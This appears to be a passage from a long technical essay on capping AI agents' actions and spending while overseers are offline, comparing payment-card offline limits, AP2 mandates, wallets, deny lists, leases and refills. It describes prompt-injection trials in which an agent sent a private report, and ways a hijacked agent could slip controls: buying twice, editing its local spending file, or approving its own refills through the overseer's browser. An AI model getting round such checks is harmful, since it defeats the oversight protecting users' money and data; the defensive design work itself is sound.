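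Budgets for actions can go wrong in ways that a single sum of money can't. Widening a permission can block a legitimate task as well as allow a forbidden one. Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once, and Agenra checks the permission for B first. If someone widens that permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up, and the agent can no longer delete B. It can, however, delete A a second time if someone restores the file, which the original rules didn't allow. Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker for such changes. In a test with 51 rule changes that they wrote themselves, it approved all 21 that kept every legitimate task working and none of the 30 that didn't.

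The part of Agenra that makes decisions has computer-checked proofs, which partly meets Anderson's third condition. The proofs don't cover the surrounding software that translates the rules and runs the tools. The system also relies on the agent being unable to run its own code inside that software, so a real deployment would need stronger separation between the two.

The security trials were small. Planted instructions led an agent built on the Qwen model to send the private report in 15 of 20 attempts without protection and in none with Agenra. For Hermes, another model, the figure fell from one in 20 to none. A simpler, handwritten guard did equally well. Without attacks, the agents finished all five test deliveries with or without a guard. Under attack, Qwen finished only 5 of 20 tasks and Hermes 10 of 20, and neither guard improved those figures. In trials with Claude models on the software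 site GitHub, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those trials couldn't show any benefit from one.

### Can a limit work without knowing the purpose?

A gateway that receives a request to email a file can check the file and the address, but not whether the user wanted the file sent or a hidden instruction triggered the request. *Kairos* (2026) argues that a check that can only allow or block requests must therefore block some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

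This objection is serious for rules that try to separate good actions from bad ones, but it is much weaker against a cap, which depends only on the size of each action. A payment chip can't distinguish a cardholder's €40 purchase from a thief's, and it doesn't need to, because the bank has already decided that it can afford to lose €150. A cap will still let a small harmful action through, so it is no use where even one such action would be intolerable.

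Rules can capture part of the purpose if the system records where information came from. Agenra can require that Alice's address come from the company directory and that the text come from the step that removes private material. But an enforcement point can apply only the requirements that someone has written down. The security trials took place before the researchers added the rule about the text. When they later replayed the agents' requests, the new rule blocked five that the old rules let through.

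*Kairos* proposes holding an agent's actions back before they take effect. Changes to files go into a staging area, and messages to outsiders are held. If the agent works overnight, the overseer could release or discard the results in the morning. In a store-and-forward payment, the customer can leave with the goods before the bank approves the charge, but here nothing takes effect until the overseer decides. However, if the agent needs a reply to a message before it can continue, it has to wait for the overseer to release the message.

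Another approach is to have a second AI model judge whether an action fits the user's request, as auto mode does. Such a model can consider purpose, which a counter can't, but some of the text it reads is written by the agent. It may also need its own connection. When Li and colleagues simulated failures such as dropped connections for two of these checks, both blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries. This is safe, but it stops all work until the connection returns. An agent could use such a check while online and fall back on a small fixed budget while offline, as a payment card does when it can't reach its issuer.

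## How do payment systems for AI agents cap spending when nobody is present?

Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent at 11 p.m. to buy a flight from Mexico City to Chicago for at most $400, then goes to sleep. At 3 a.m. an airline cuts its fare to $380, and the agent has to pay before someone else takes the seat. The traveller is not awake to approve the purchase, but the airline, the card network and the bank are all online.

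When the user is absent but the payment network is still reachable, a company in the payment chain can keep a running total of the agent's spending and refuse any payment that would exceed the limit, so the agent doesn't have to keep the total itself. During an outage, a contactless card's chip has to keep the total because the terminal can't reach the issuer, even though the cardholder is present.

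The traveller could sign a mandate, give the agent a restricted card credential, put $400 in a separate wallet, or combine these for a single purchase. People already use agents for purchases of roughly this size. Meta told investors in October 2026 that purchases through its Muse agent averaged over $200 (Birch, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, 2026). In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

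### A signed mandate

A mandate is a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy, and within what limits. Google announced a standard for mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. According to *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026), a new version in April 2026 added support for purchases made while the user is away.

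Before going to bed, the traveller approves an "open" mandate, which sets conditions for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet. When the agent finds a flight, it signs a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase. Each mandate has two parts. The checkout part shows the airline what the agent may buy, and the payment part shows the companies handling the money how much it may pay.

Under AP2's main specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent drafts the open mandate from the traveller's request. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a phone wallet, then shows the mandate to the traveller and signs it once the traveller agrees. The trusted surface must not use a language model. The mandate contains the agent's public key, so nobody can use the mandate without the matching private key.

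AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign in the traveller's place with its own key, if the other companies trust that provider. The airline can then rely only on the provider's claim that the traveller agreed, much as a chip may have to rely only on a network's claim that a reply came from a stand-in and not from the bank.

At 3 a.m. the purchase goes through these steps, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*:

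1. The airline sends the agent a signed offer for the flight at $380.
2. The agent signs a closed mandate containing a hash of that offer, which is a short code that changes if any detail of the offer changes.
3. The agent sends the payment parts of both mandates to the credential provider, the company that holds the traveller's card details. The provider checks the conditions and returns a payment token.
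4. The agent sends the token and the checkout parts to the airline, which checks them against its offer and starts the payment.
5. The airline and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If the fare rises to $395 before step 4, the airline makes a new offer. The hash no longer matches, so the airline must reject the old mandate. The agent can then sign a new one without waking the traveller, because $395 is still under the limit. If the fare rises to $410, the credential provider's check fails. The currency must also match, so a fare of 400 pounds can't pass as 400 dollars. In 2014, British Visa credit cards had no such rule for foreign currencies.

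The airline or the credential provider can also require input from the traveller. AP2 gives the example of a request that doesn't name a specific product, which might well include "a flight to Chicago". The agent then has to wait until morning, when the cheap fare may be gone. The traveller also needs a mandate that lasts overnight. AP2 recommends making mandates as short-lived as the task allows, and the one in its sample code expires after an hour.

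#### Could the agent buy two flights?

If the connection drops after the agent has submitted the purchase, AP2 forbids the agent to try again under the same open mandate until it receives a receipt rejecting the first attempt. If no receipt arrives, the traveller may be left without a flight, but the rule should prevent a double booking. Agenra similarly does not refund an action that may already have happened.

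This rule is harder to enforce against an agent that is following a hidden instruction from a web page. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. Yet it makes the agent's own side responsible for preventing a second purchase. Credential providers, networks and payment processors are allowed, but not required, to reject overlapping mandates.

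The wording also assigns the duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, meaning the AI model itself. This is probably a slip, because AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests that ordinary code should check each mandate before signing it. That check would work if the model couldn't reach the signing key or change the code. If it could, the agent could buy a $380 flight from each of two airlines, and each purchase would pass the $400 check.

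#### Who keeps the total?

A mandate can include a budget as well as a maximum price. AP2's *Payment Mandate*, which defines these conditions, allows a payment under a budget only if:

*earlier payments + this payment ≤ budget*

With a $400 budget, the agent could buy the $380 flight but couldn't then add a $25 seat reservation, because the total would be $405. The rule counts the current payment, so it avoids the overspending that can happen on cards that check only earlier payments. But it doesn't subtract refunds, so if the airline cancelled the flight and returned the money, the agent would still have only $20 to spend.

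The AP2 specification is inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum price in cents, and a sample mandate shows $200 as 20000. But another example sets the maximum at 100.50, which isn't a whole number of cents, and the budget example is 1000.00 with no unit. If one company wrote a $400 budget as 40000 and another read that figure as dollars, the cap would be $40,000. Companies that all use Google's software would presumably avoid this.

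To enforce a budget, someone must also keep a running total of what the agent has spent. AP2 requires the credential provider and the card network, if there is one, to check the conditions, but it doesn't specify which of them keeps the total. If a mandate allows two cards from different providers, neither provider sees all the spending. Some software doesn't keep a total. For example, Farigate, a small company whose product checks AP2 mandates, records a budget as evidence but doesn't yet enforce it.

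PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent allowed to spend $300 a month on groceries. A fourth purchase could exceed the limit even though the card credential is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. In September 2026, EMVCo, the card networks' standards body, said in a draft framework that such budgets may need a shared record. It proposed "Intent Services", through which the companies in a payment could register a user's instructions and look them up later.

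This would be a central counter for agents, but it doesn't exist yet. EMVCo took comments on the draft until 30 September, and the draft creates no new requirements for subscription merchants, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*. Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, and Mastercard has contributed a compatible system called Verifiable Intent, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April. The group is still developing its payment specifications from the two, according to FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*.

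### A restricted card credential

The traveller could instead let the agent pay with a token, a substitute card number that works only under certain conditions. According to Davidovic and Tourpe, Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's agent programme combine tokens with registration and digital signatures so that shops can tell an approved agent from a malicious bot. AP2 can use such tokens too, because a credential provider may get one from the card network in step 3.

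A token that covers only the $380 offer can't be used for a second flight, but the agent needs a new token whenever the fare changes. A token that covers any purchase up to $400 at that airline lets the agent accept a $395 fare immediately, but it may also let the agent buy twice unless someone counts the purchases.

The issuer is well placed to track spending because it receives each payment request online. But it sees only payments on its own card, and it can apply the traveller's $400 limit only if somebody has told it the limit. Visa gives much of the responsibility to the platform that runs the agent. The platform must register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a note from the American law firm Goodwin.

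The issuer can still interrupt the purchase by asking the cardholder to confirm it, for example in a banking app. If the cardholder is asleep, the request goes unanswered and the payment presumably fails. An issuer that often asks for confirmation will therefore block many of the overnight purchases that people want agents to make.

Visa announced live agent transactions in July 2026, according to Birch, and released a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for agents, in November, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are working on common standards for identifying agents, but each will keep its own risk controls, according to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent* (2026). Two networks could therefore recognise the same agent without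 either having a record of what it had spent through the other.

### A prefunded wallet

The simplest way to cap an agent's spending is to give it a wallet holding a limited sum, such as $400. Fireblocks, which stores digital currency for companies, documents a wallet of this kind for agents that pay through x402, a standard for automatic payments on the web. The agent "enforces no spending limit of its own" and has no private keys, so Fireblocks signs each payment under the rules the wallet's owner has set.

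Those rules can cap each payment and the total per hour or per day, restrict who receives the money, and require a person to approve large payments. The wallet's balance also limits spending, even if the owner gets the rules wrong. Fireblocks recommends that two people approve any change to the rules, so nobody can quietly increase an agent's allowance. This design is probably the closest of the three to the card's chip, because its limits hold even if an attacker takes over the agent's computer.

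The owner funds the wallet and sets general rules but doesn't sign anything for a particular flight. The agent can spend the money on anything those rules allow. Before paying, it normally checks that the wallet has enough money, but this check doesn't protect against a bad price. Without a rule to stop it, a funded wallet "pays whatever the merchant quotes", so if the fare rises from $380 to $399 while the agent is paying, the wallet can pay $399.

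A retry can leave a merchant unpaid because the agent's payment begins as a signed promise, and the money moves later, when a service working for the merchant settles it. If the agent signs a second $380 payment before the first has settled, the wallet may still appear to hold $400. Only one of the two payments can then go through, so the owner loses at most $400, but the other merchant has a signed promise that the wallet can't cover. A daily limit at Fireblocks could prevent this if payments count toward it when Fireblocks signs them.

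Dakota, another payments provider, handles a similar problem by subtracting scheduled payments from the agent's remaining budget in advance. A payment due next month counts against next month's budget. This resembles O'Neil's escrow method for databases.

If the owner requires approval for payments above $200, Fireblocks sends the request to the approver's phone, and the flight purchase waits until someone answers. The owner could raise the threshold to $400 for one night and rely on the balance to limit spending. Fireblocks is mainly concerned with much smaller payments, and suggests capping each at $1 or less.

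#### The effect of automatic refills

Fireblocks advises companies to keep balances small and top them up on a schedule. This limits how much can be lost at once, but if the top-ups are automatic, nobody has to check how the agent used the last one. A card that refills its allowance without proof from the issuer has the same weakness.

The table shows the most a hijacked agent could spend in four weeks under several arrangements, each of which someone might call a $400 limit.

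| Arrangement | Most the agent could spend | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandate with a maximum price but no budget | $400 per purchase, with no fixed total | The agent's signing code, or a provider that chooses to reject repeats |
| AP2 mandate with a $400 budget | $400 | Someone keeping a complete total |
| Card token for one $380 offer | $380, if the agent can't get another token | The platform and the card network |
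| Wallet with $400 and no refill | $400 | The balance |
| Wallet with $400, refilled every week | $1,600 | The balance and the refill schedule |

The table assumes that the agent can't pay in any other way, such as through an airline account with a saved card.

### When the payment system is unreachable

None of these designs can complete a purchase if the payment system is down. In AP2, the agent needs a token from the credential provider. A card token needs the network and the issuer, and a Fireblocks wallet needs Fireblocks to sign.

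An airline could check part of a mandate offline, because it needs only public keys to verify the signatures and can compare the flight with the mandate's conditions itself. But it couldn't tell whether the agent had already used the same mandate at another airline. Similarly, an offline terminal can't tell whether the owner of a genuine card has already spent all the money in the account.

Some software keeps a running count of spending on the user's computer. Bernstein's *Verifiable spending mandates*, the documentation for an open-source tool, describes a local file that records spending and a check that refuses any payment over the cap. During an outage, the tool could keep counting but couldn't move money. The file is also less secure than a card's chip, unless something prevents the agent from editing it.

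The payment card therefore remains the model for spending when both the overseer and the payment system are out of reach, because it keeps count of offline spending in a chip that the spender can't alter. An agent would need something similar, such as protected hardware that signs payments and a seller willing to accept them before any money moves. This is hardly worth building for an agent that buys a flight overnight, because an airline that can't take the payment immediately can probably take it an hour later.

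### Separating intention, authorisation and settlement

Davidovic and Tourpe propose separating the AI model that plans from the fixed rules that authorise and settle payments, which helps to show where these checks belong. If the agent proposed a $410 flight, the authorisation layer would send the proposal back, and the agent could look for a cheaper one. The settlement layer moves the money for an approved payment without reinterpreting the instruction.

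The separation matters most for settlement, because a completed payment may be impossible to reverse. Davidovic and Tourpe accept the use of AI models in payments, as long as an independent check comes before any irreversible step.

AP2 belongs in the authorisation layer, but it doesn't fit there completely. The agent drafts the conditions that the layer will enforce, so a misunderstanding can become a signed rule if the traveller approves it without reading closely. The main check against buying twice is also on the agent's side. The framework suggests moving that check to the credential provider or the network.

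Mandates also change what it means to authorise a payment. Under most payment rules, each payment should be traceable to an instruction from the account holder, but the traveller never gave an instruction to buy this flight at this price. Davidovic and Tourpe call this the "instruction gap". They expect the cost to fall on both account holders, through unexpected payments, and payment companies, through disputes.

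They also warn that thousands of agents using the same model and watching the same fares may all pay within the same few seconds. The combined rush could strain the payment system even if every payment is within its cap. Requiring a person to approve large payments would slow them down, but the delay can cause problems when a company has timed its payments carefully.

### Can a restriction stay with the agent's provider?

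The authorisation layer can enforce only the restrictions that reach it. In the Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop records a valid order, the payment service records the charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

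An agent may be using a general permission that the user granted weeks earlier. The shop receives a valid access token, which shows that the agent is allowed to use the account but not what the user asked for today. Any restriction in today's request stays with the provider, and the shop cannot check it.

Luitel proposes that the provider sign a record linking the user, the agent and the task's limits, and that the shop check the purchase against this record before accepting it. Every company would also include a reference number for the task in its records. In Luitel's view, AP2 provides part of this, since it can show what the user approved and what each company saw. But it doesn't specify who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the evidence.

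AP2's design addresses part of the argument. A shop that follows it must receive a checkout mandate before completing an agent's purchase, and a user who only wanted a search would not have signed one. The shirt order would fail unless the agent could also check out as an ordinary customer. The argument is therefore strongest against agents that log in to accounts with the user's full permissions, which can buy things without AP2.

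The problem remains even when everyone uses mandates, because some restrictions have no standard form. AP2's built-in conditions cover price, budget, timing, sellers, payment methods and lists of acceptable products, but not a minimum time between connecting flights. Developers can define new conditions, but until the airline's software supports one for connection times, the agent alone handles that part of the traveller's request.

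A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct NIST, the government's standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. Luitel points out that the bill doesn't expressly require evidence connecting the records of all the companies involved. NIST's initial work on agent identity covers agents inside organisations, which leaves out the shopping agents in these examples.

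### Who pays for the wrong flight?

Suppose the agent has a $400 cap and buys a $390 flight with a one-hour connection in Houston, where the traveller has to clear customs and recheck bags. The cap has worked, but the traveller will probably miss the second flight. Goodwin uses a similar itinerary to show how a purchase can meet every condition the user set and still be useless.

In the United States, the traveller's rights against the bank depend on how the agent paid. If the money came from a bank account, the law presumes that the traveller authorised the payment by giving the agent the credentials, even if the agent exceeded its instructions. Credit card rules arguably lead to the same result, because they treat a payment as authorised if the person making it appeared to have authority. Companies sending wire transfers usually must accept any payment that passed the security procedure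 they agreed with their bank.

Credit card customers can also dispute a purchase that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss. Goodwin warns that customers who just dislike what an agent chose may claim one of these grounds. In the flight example, the airline could reply that it is providing the journey it sold.

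With a prefunded wallet, the transfer is irreversible, so the traveller would have to ask the airline for a refund. The fixed balance protects the traveller against a large loss but helps less with a small one.

The traveller might also have a claim against the company that provides the agent. Goodwin considers this the least settled question, because American payment law doesn't address it. Courts would have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The traveller could argue that a request for a flight implies one the traveller can catch. The provider could reply that the traveller approved the conditions and didn't mention connections. Following Visa's rules may protect the provider from Visa's penalties, but it doesn't prevent such a claim.

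Merchants face some of the same uncertainty. A large airline may be able to make the agent's provider accept the risk by contract, but a small shop probably can't. Davidovic and Tourpe are also less confident than Goodwin about how risk is divided between customers and banks. They say it is hard under existing rules to separate unauthorised use from a customer's negligence when an agent sends money to the wrong place. This may be partly because Goodwin is describing American law, while their IMF note covers many countries.

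Goodwin advises providers to ask users how much discretion the agent has over anything they haven't specified, and to pause for confirmation when a purchase is unusual. For an overnight flight, the fare may be lost during the pause. The provider has to weigh that risk against the cost of a bad booking, which can exceed the cap. If the traveller misses the connection, a hotel and a new ticket from Houston could easily cost more than $400.

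## How can permission be withdrawn from a card or an agent that is out of contact?

*Contactless card fraud warning* (Lipson, 2016), an investigation for the consumer website MoneySavingExpert, describes how thieves stole a British man's car in November 2015 with two bank cards in the glove box. His bank, Halifax, cancelled and replaced the cards. The following July, someone used the cancelled debit card to make five contactless payments, nearly £30 in all, at a shop 30 miles away. Halifax refunded the money but couldn't tell him how much longer the card would work.

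Other cardholders then came forward. *Contactless card fraud cases continue to surface following MSE investigation* (Lipson, 2016) describes a woman who cancelled three stolen cards about an hour after the theft. The thief still spent £206 with them over roughly a week, in supermarkets and cafés and on the London Underground. Another customer found 11 payments, worth just under £50, spread over more than four months. The Week's *Are contactless cards a fraud risk even after being cancelled?* cites a similar case from The Guardian, of a woman who lost £135 after reporting her card stolen.

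### Why the cancellation didn't reach the card

All 16 card providers in Lipson's first investigation said their contactless cards could work after cancellation. The bank had recorded the cancellation, but a shop that accepted a small payment offline didn't contact the bank until later, usually overnight and sometimes after a few days. Visa's floor limit for contactless payments was then £15. The banks were relying on the card soon being used at a terminal that went online, but that might not happen if it was used for only a few cheap purchases.

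The limits kept the losses small but set no deadline for spending the allowance. The Halifax card may have sat unused from November to July with its allowance intact. Even an online refusal might not have disabled it, since the bank's reply usually doesn't reach a tapped card.

Once the stored payments arrived, the card being offline no longer prevented the banks from applying the cancellation, because they had records of both. Nine of the 16 providers still took the money from the customer's account automatically and mostly left the customer to notice.

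### Moving payments online

Bailey (2017), who then ran the Financial Conduct Authority, wrote in *Guest Comment* that 45% of payments on British contactless cards were still going through offline in March 2017. Shops often found it cheaper or more convenient to send payments later, and some sellers, such as airlines in flight, had to.

The card networks dealt with this by moving most payments online. According to French (2018), in *Visa, Mastercard and American Express act to tackle contactless card security flaw*, Visa said that the vast majority of its contactless payments had been online since October 2017, Mastercard aimed to reach the same point by March 2018, and American Express planned to cut its floor limit to zero for most contactless payments over the next 18 months. In January 2018 the regulator's chairman told MPs that offline payments were still the weakness (Mason, 2018, *Contactless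 card security flaw still not fully fixed 18 months on*). A year later, Woolard (2019), in *Guest comment*, said on the regulator's behalf that almost all contactless payments went online.

Mastercard put the remainder at about 1% of British contactless payments, mostly on public transport, according to Which?'s *The fault in our cards*. The article warned that freezing a card in a banking app doesn't stop those payments either.

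The networks made it rare for a card to pay while out of contact, but they did not make such a card easier to cancel. For most shops, this meant giving up the offline allowance. Giving it up was worthwhile as long as connections were reliable.

### Lists of refused cards at ticket gates

A ticket gate can't wait for the card's issuer to approve each tap. American Express (2026) says a tap should take at most half a second. Consult Hyperion's *ODA is a good thing and not only for transit operators* (2016) reports measurements in which the issuer's reply alone typically took between half a second and two seconds. The exchange between card and reader takes another 300 to 400 milliseconds. The gate does have time to check the card's signature, which adds only about 50 milliseconds.

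Transport operators therefore keep a deny list of cards that their gates should refuse. Visa's *Mass Transit Transaction Workflows* sets out the order of events for several card networks. The gate checks that the card is not on the list, and in most versions it also checks the card's signature and expiry date, before letting the passenger in. While the passenger is travelling, the operator's central system checks the card with the issuer. If the issuer refuses the card, the operator adds it to the list and sends the new list to the gates.

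A stolen card that its owner has cancelled can thus get at least one ride. It may get more, because a gate has only the list it last downloaded. Littlepay, a company that runs such systems, says on its help page *How quickly will a card be added to the deny list?* that it adds a refused card at once and that ticket machines usually fetch the list every 15 minutes. If a gate fetches the list at 9:00 and the issuer refuses a card at 9:01, the gate will accept that card until 9:15. Any bus that lost its connection at 8:00 will accept the card until the connection returns.

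Under Mastercard's *First Ride Risk*, the issuer pays a fare it has refused if this is the first refusal since it last approved the card and the fare is below a threshold set for the country. The operator presumably bears the cost of any further rides allowed by an out-of-date list. Transport for London (TfL) handles about 4.4 million contactless journeys a day. *Revolutionising Transit Payments* (Kershaw, 2025), a presentation by TfL's head of payment operations, lists bad debts as one of the three main payment problems with contactless travel.

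A deny list can also fail if it blocks only one card number, because the same account may be available on several devices. About 60% of London's contactless journeys are now made with phones and other devices. Littlepay's *PAR Deny Lists* describes lists that block the whole account. An overseer withdrawing an AI agent's password would likewise have to withdraw the passwords of any copies of that agent and any other agents it started.

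### Why offline payments came back

In 2025 the Nordic countries again wanted the offline allowance. Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Estonia were planning offline card payments as a backup after several incidents of unexplained damage to undersea infrastructure in the Baltic, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Nordics and Estonia plan offline card payment back-up if internet cut* (2025). By the summer of 2026, Sweden and Denmark were operating schemes and Iceland had begun to introduce one.

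| Country | Amount | How customers pay | How long | What they can buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | At least 2,000 kronor per purchase, and a total per card of at least a household's essentials for a week | Plastic card and PIN | Up to 7 days | Food, medicines, and fuel at staffed stations |
| Iceland | Up to 50,000 krónur per card, or more if the issuer agrees | Plastic card and PIN | No period stated | Groceries, fuel, medicine, and other goods if the issuer agrees |
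| Denmark | No single national figure | Card or phone wallet | At least 7 days | Groceries and medicines; other shops can join |

The Swedish terms come from the Riksbank, which also asks shops to set their terminals to try to contact the issuer first for every payment. The Icelandic terms come from Iceland's central bank, which reminds customers to memorise their PINs because they can't look them up in an app when the internet is down.

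Denmark's scheme was tested in May 2026, when the payment processor Nets had a technical failure. Many grocery customers didn't notice, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *Danes are paying more digitally* (2026). At that point the scheme worked in most national supermarket chains, but only 40% of pharmacies were due to have it in June, and the rest by the end of September, according to the Danish Payments Council's *Status of the card payment contingency measure in Denmark*. The Council adds that staff in small shops usually have to switch the terminal to offline mode by hand.

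Norway and Finland have gone less far. Norges Bank recommends that shops consider offline payments as a backup. In *On card-based payments during prolonged disruptions* (2025), Finance Finland, the banks' trade body, estimates that card payments could continue for roughly a week in a long disruption, and it prefers voluntary preparation to legislation.

These schemes bring back the problem that the British networks had spent two years removing. If a customer reports a stolen card on the first day of a week-long outage, shops may not find out until the seventh. The bank can't lower the card's limits in the meantime either. According to Finance Finland, as usual with offline payments, the issuer bears the loss on purchases that the chip approved with a PIN, and the shop bears it on payments stored for later approval, which the issuer will refuse because the card is blocked.

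The Swedish and Icelandic schemes reduce the risk mainly by requiring a PIN, which the thieves in the British cases didn't need. They also try to contact the issuer first, which confines the risk to actual outages. But a PIN helps only when the wrong person has the card. If the bank wants to withdraw permission from the cardholder, who knows the PIN, only the allowance limits spending during the outage. An overseer who has stopped trusting an AI agent has the same problem as the bank, because the agent already has whatever credentials it needs.

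### Permission that ends by itself

A lease is permission that ends at a set time unless someone renews it. Gray and Cheriton introduced the idea in their 1989 paper *Leases*, to manage computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server won't let anyone else change the file without that computer's consent. If the computer crashes or loses its connection and can't give consent, the server can wait until the lease runs out. The computer may then no longer rely on its copy, and the server can allow the change.

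An overseer can withdraw an agent's permission by not renewing its lease. A payment card's expiry date acts as a very long lease, usually lasting several years. A much shorter one would have stopped the Halifax card long before July, but a plastic card has no battery and can't keep time, so it depends on the terminal for the date. An agent's enforcement point normally runs on a computer with a clock, which must be reasonably accurate and protected from changes by the agent. Gray and Cheriton point out that if the holder's clock runs slow, the holder will keep using a lease after the server considers it expired.

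#### Ten minutes or 24 hours?

Suppose an agent buys computing time and data for a research project at a steady €0.50 a minute, or €30 an hour. At 1 a.m. it loses contact with its overseer for six hours, just after renewing its lease. The most it can spend before contact returns is:

*spending = rate × the shorter of (time left on the lease) and (length of the outage)*

| | 10-minute lease | 24-hour lease |
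|---|---|---|
| Time the agent can keep working | 10 minutes | 6 hours |
| Spending during the outage | €5 | €180 |
| Time it stands idle | 5 hours 50 minutes | None |
| Spending with a €50 allowance as well | €5 | €50 |

If the overseer had discovered at 1:01 that the agent was following a hidden instruction from a web page, the short lease would have saved €175. But the short lease wasted most of a night if the agent was working properly. The better length depends on how often each case occurs and how much is lost when it does, so no single length suits every agent. A day-long outage would raise the figure for the long lease to €720.

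The calculation also assumes that the agent spends at its usual rate. A hijacked agent might spend €50 a minute, which would come to €500 even on a ten-minute lease. Because a lease limits only time, an overseer who wants a firm maximum on spending still needs an allowance. The lease stops an unused permission from staying valid for months, which an allowance alone doesn't do.

Short leases also have to be renewed often. An agent that waits until the last second to renew will stop if the connection fails at that moment. If it renews a ten-minute lease every five minutes, it always has at least five minutes left and can keep working through any shorter break, but it then makes 288 renewals a day. No person can consider that many requests, and the approval rates in Claude Code suggest that someone who tried would approve most of them without considering them.

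### Expiry, lists and check-ins

Engineers say that a check "fails open" if the action goes ahead when the check can't be completed, as at a ticket gate with an old list. It "fails closed" if the action is blocked, as in a shop whose floor limit is zero.

| Method | What must be reachable for a withdrawal to take effect | What happens without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Nothing, but the enforcement point needs a reliable clock | Open until the time runs out, then closed |
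| List of withdrawn credentials | The source of the list, from every service the agent uses | Open, unless services refuse all agents once their list is too old |
| Regular check-in | The overseer's server, from the enforcement point | Closed if a missing answer means stop, open if it means carry on |

A list of revoked credentials works even when nobody can reach the agent. An agent on a stolen laptop may never contact its overseer again, but if it tries to buy something, the shop can look up its credential and refuse the sale. But every service has to check the list, because one that doesn't will accept the credential until it expires.

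Expiry and lists work well together because a withdrawn credential has to stay on the list only until it expires. Credentials that last for years therefore make the list long. If a credential lasts ten minutes and gates or shops fetch the list every 15, the credential would usually expire before they received the list showing its withdrawal, so the list would be of little use.

Requiring a check-in before every action gives the overseer the most control, and most contactless payments in Britain now work this way. However, it also stops the agent whenever the connection fails. If the agent instead checks in every ten minutes and stops when it gets no reply, it effectively has a ten-minute lease. A check-in that lets the agent carry on without a reply deserves the most suspicion, because it looks like supervision while the connection works but gives the overseer no control once contact is lost,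 which is when the check-in was meant to help.

### Who may refill an agent's allowance?

Mastercard warns that an account may not be in good standing even after a transport operator has collected a refused first fare. The card stays on the deny list until the issuer approves a new request. Similarly, a run of completed purchases shows that an agent's payments work, but its overseer may no longer want it to make them.

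On a strictly configured card, only an authenticated reply from the issuer refills the allowance. For an agent whose passwords and keys are in a separate gateway, a refill could go like this:

1. The gateway sends the overseer its record of everything the agent has done since the last refill, along with a new random number.
2. The overseer reviews the record and signs a reply containing the agent's identity, the new allowance, an expiry time and the random number.
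3. The gateway checks the signature and the number, then sets the remaining allowance to the new figure.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse last week's approval. Setting the allowance to €50 is also safer than adding €50, because a message that arrives twice then does no harm. The agent can carry these messages, just as a shop's terminal carries the issuer's reply to the chip, but it must have no access to the overseer's signing key, even indirectly. For example, if the overseer approves refills by clicking a button on a web page, an agent that can operate the overseer's browser can approve its own refills.

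#### What should the overseer review first?

The record should come from the gateway, because the agent may misreport its work by mistake or because of instructions on a hostile web page. It should include refused requests, which may be the first sign of trouble, actions whose outcome is still unknown, and commitments that will cost money later. An agent that has spent only €12 of its €50 may have spent it on the first month of four subscriptions at €3 a month each. Since the gateway counts only what passes through it, the overseer should occasionally compare the total with the bank's records.

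The less often someone can review the agent's record, the larger its allowance has to be. The agent in the earlier example spends €50 in 100 minutes. If a person reviews its record only twice a day, 12 hours apart, it needs €360 each time to work without a pause. To risk less than that, an overseer has to review more often, slow the agent down or accept that it will sometimes stop.

The lease and the money can follow different timetables. A server acting for the overseer could renew a ten-minute lease automatically as long as nobody has withdrawn permission, while a person refills the €50 after reading the record. The 288 daily renewals then add nothing to the budget, and losing contact still stops the agent within ten minutes. This seems better than using a single permission for both purposes.

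#### Refills that the agent can trigger

An agent that can trigger its own refill has the same weak limit as a wallet with automatic top-ups. This can be hard to spot. For example, a rule might add €50 whenever a task is complete but let the agent decide when that is. The agent can then refill its budget just by continuing to work, even if it intends nothing improper.

An agent should be able to ask to spend more, since otherwise it might stop because it is €2 short. The overseer can consider the request, but also needs some evidence that the agent didn't produce before deciding.

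A merchant's permission to charge a customer can survive the cancellation of the customer's card. Visa, Mastercard and American Express all run services that send a customer's new card details to merchants that had saved the old ones, according to Which?'s *Why cancelling your card might not stop fraud*. The services keep subscriptions going when a card expires, but they can also pass on the new details after a customer has cancelled a card because of fraud. Overseers of agents face the same risk with any system that automatically issues new credentials when old ones end. Withdrawing the current credential achieves little unless the overseer also stops the system from issuing the next one.

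### Stopping halfway through a task

Blocking a card can also harm its holder. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman considered a complaint from a man after Transport for London blocked his contactless card between journeys. When he asked about the problem, staff wrongly told him he had no unpaid fares. He couldn't complete his next journey with the card, received a penalty fare and missed an exam. The ombudsman found Transport for London at fault for the wrong answer, but did not find that this error was the main cause of what followed.

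Under the usual transport rules, the operator asks the issuer during the first ride and applies a refusal only to the next one. This avoids stranding the passenger inside the system and costs one fare. But the operator decides what counts as a ride. The man on his way to an exam needed two rides to get there, and the gap between them was a bad place to stop him.

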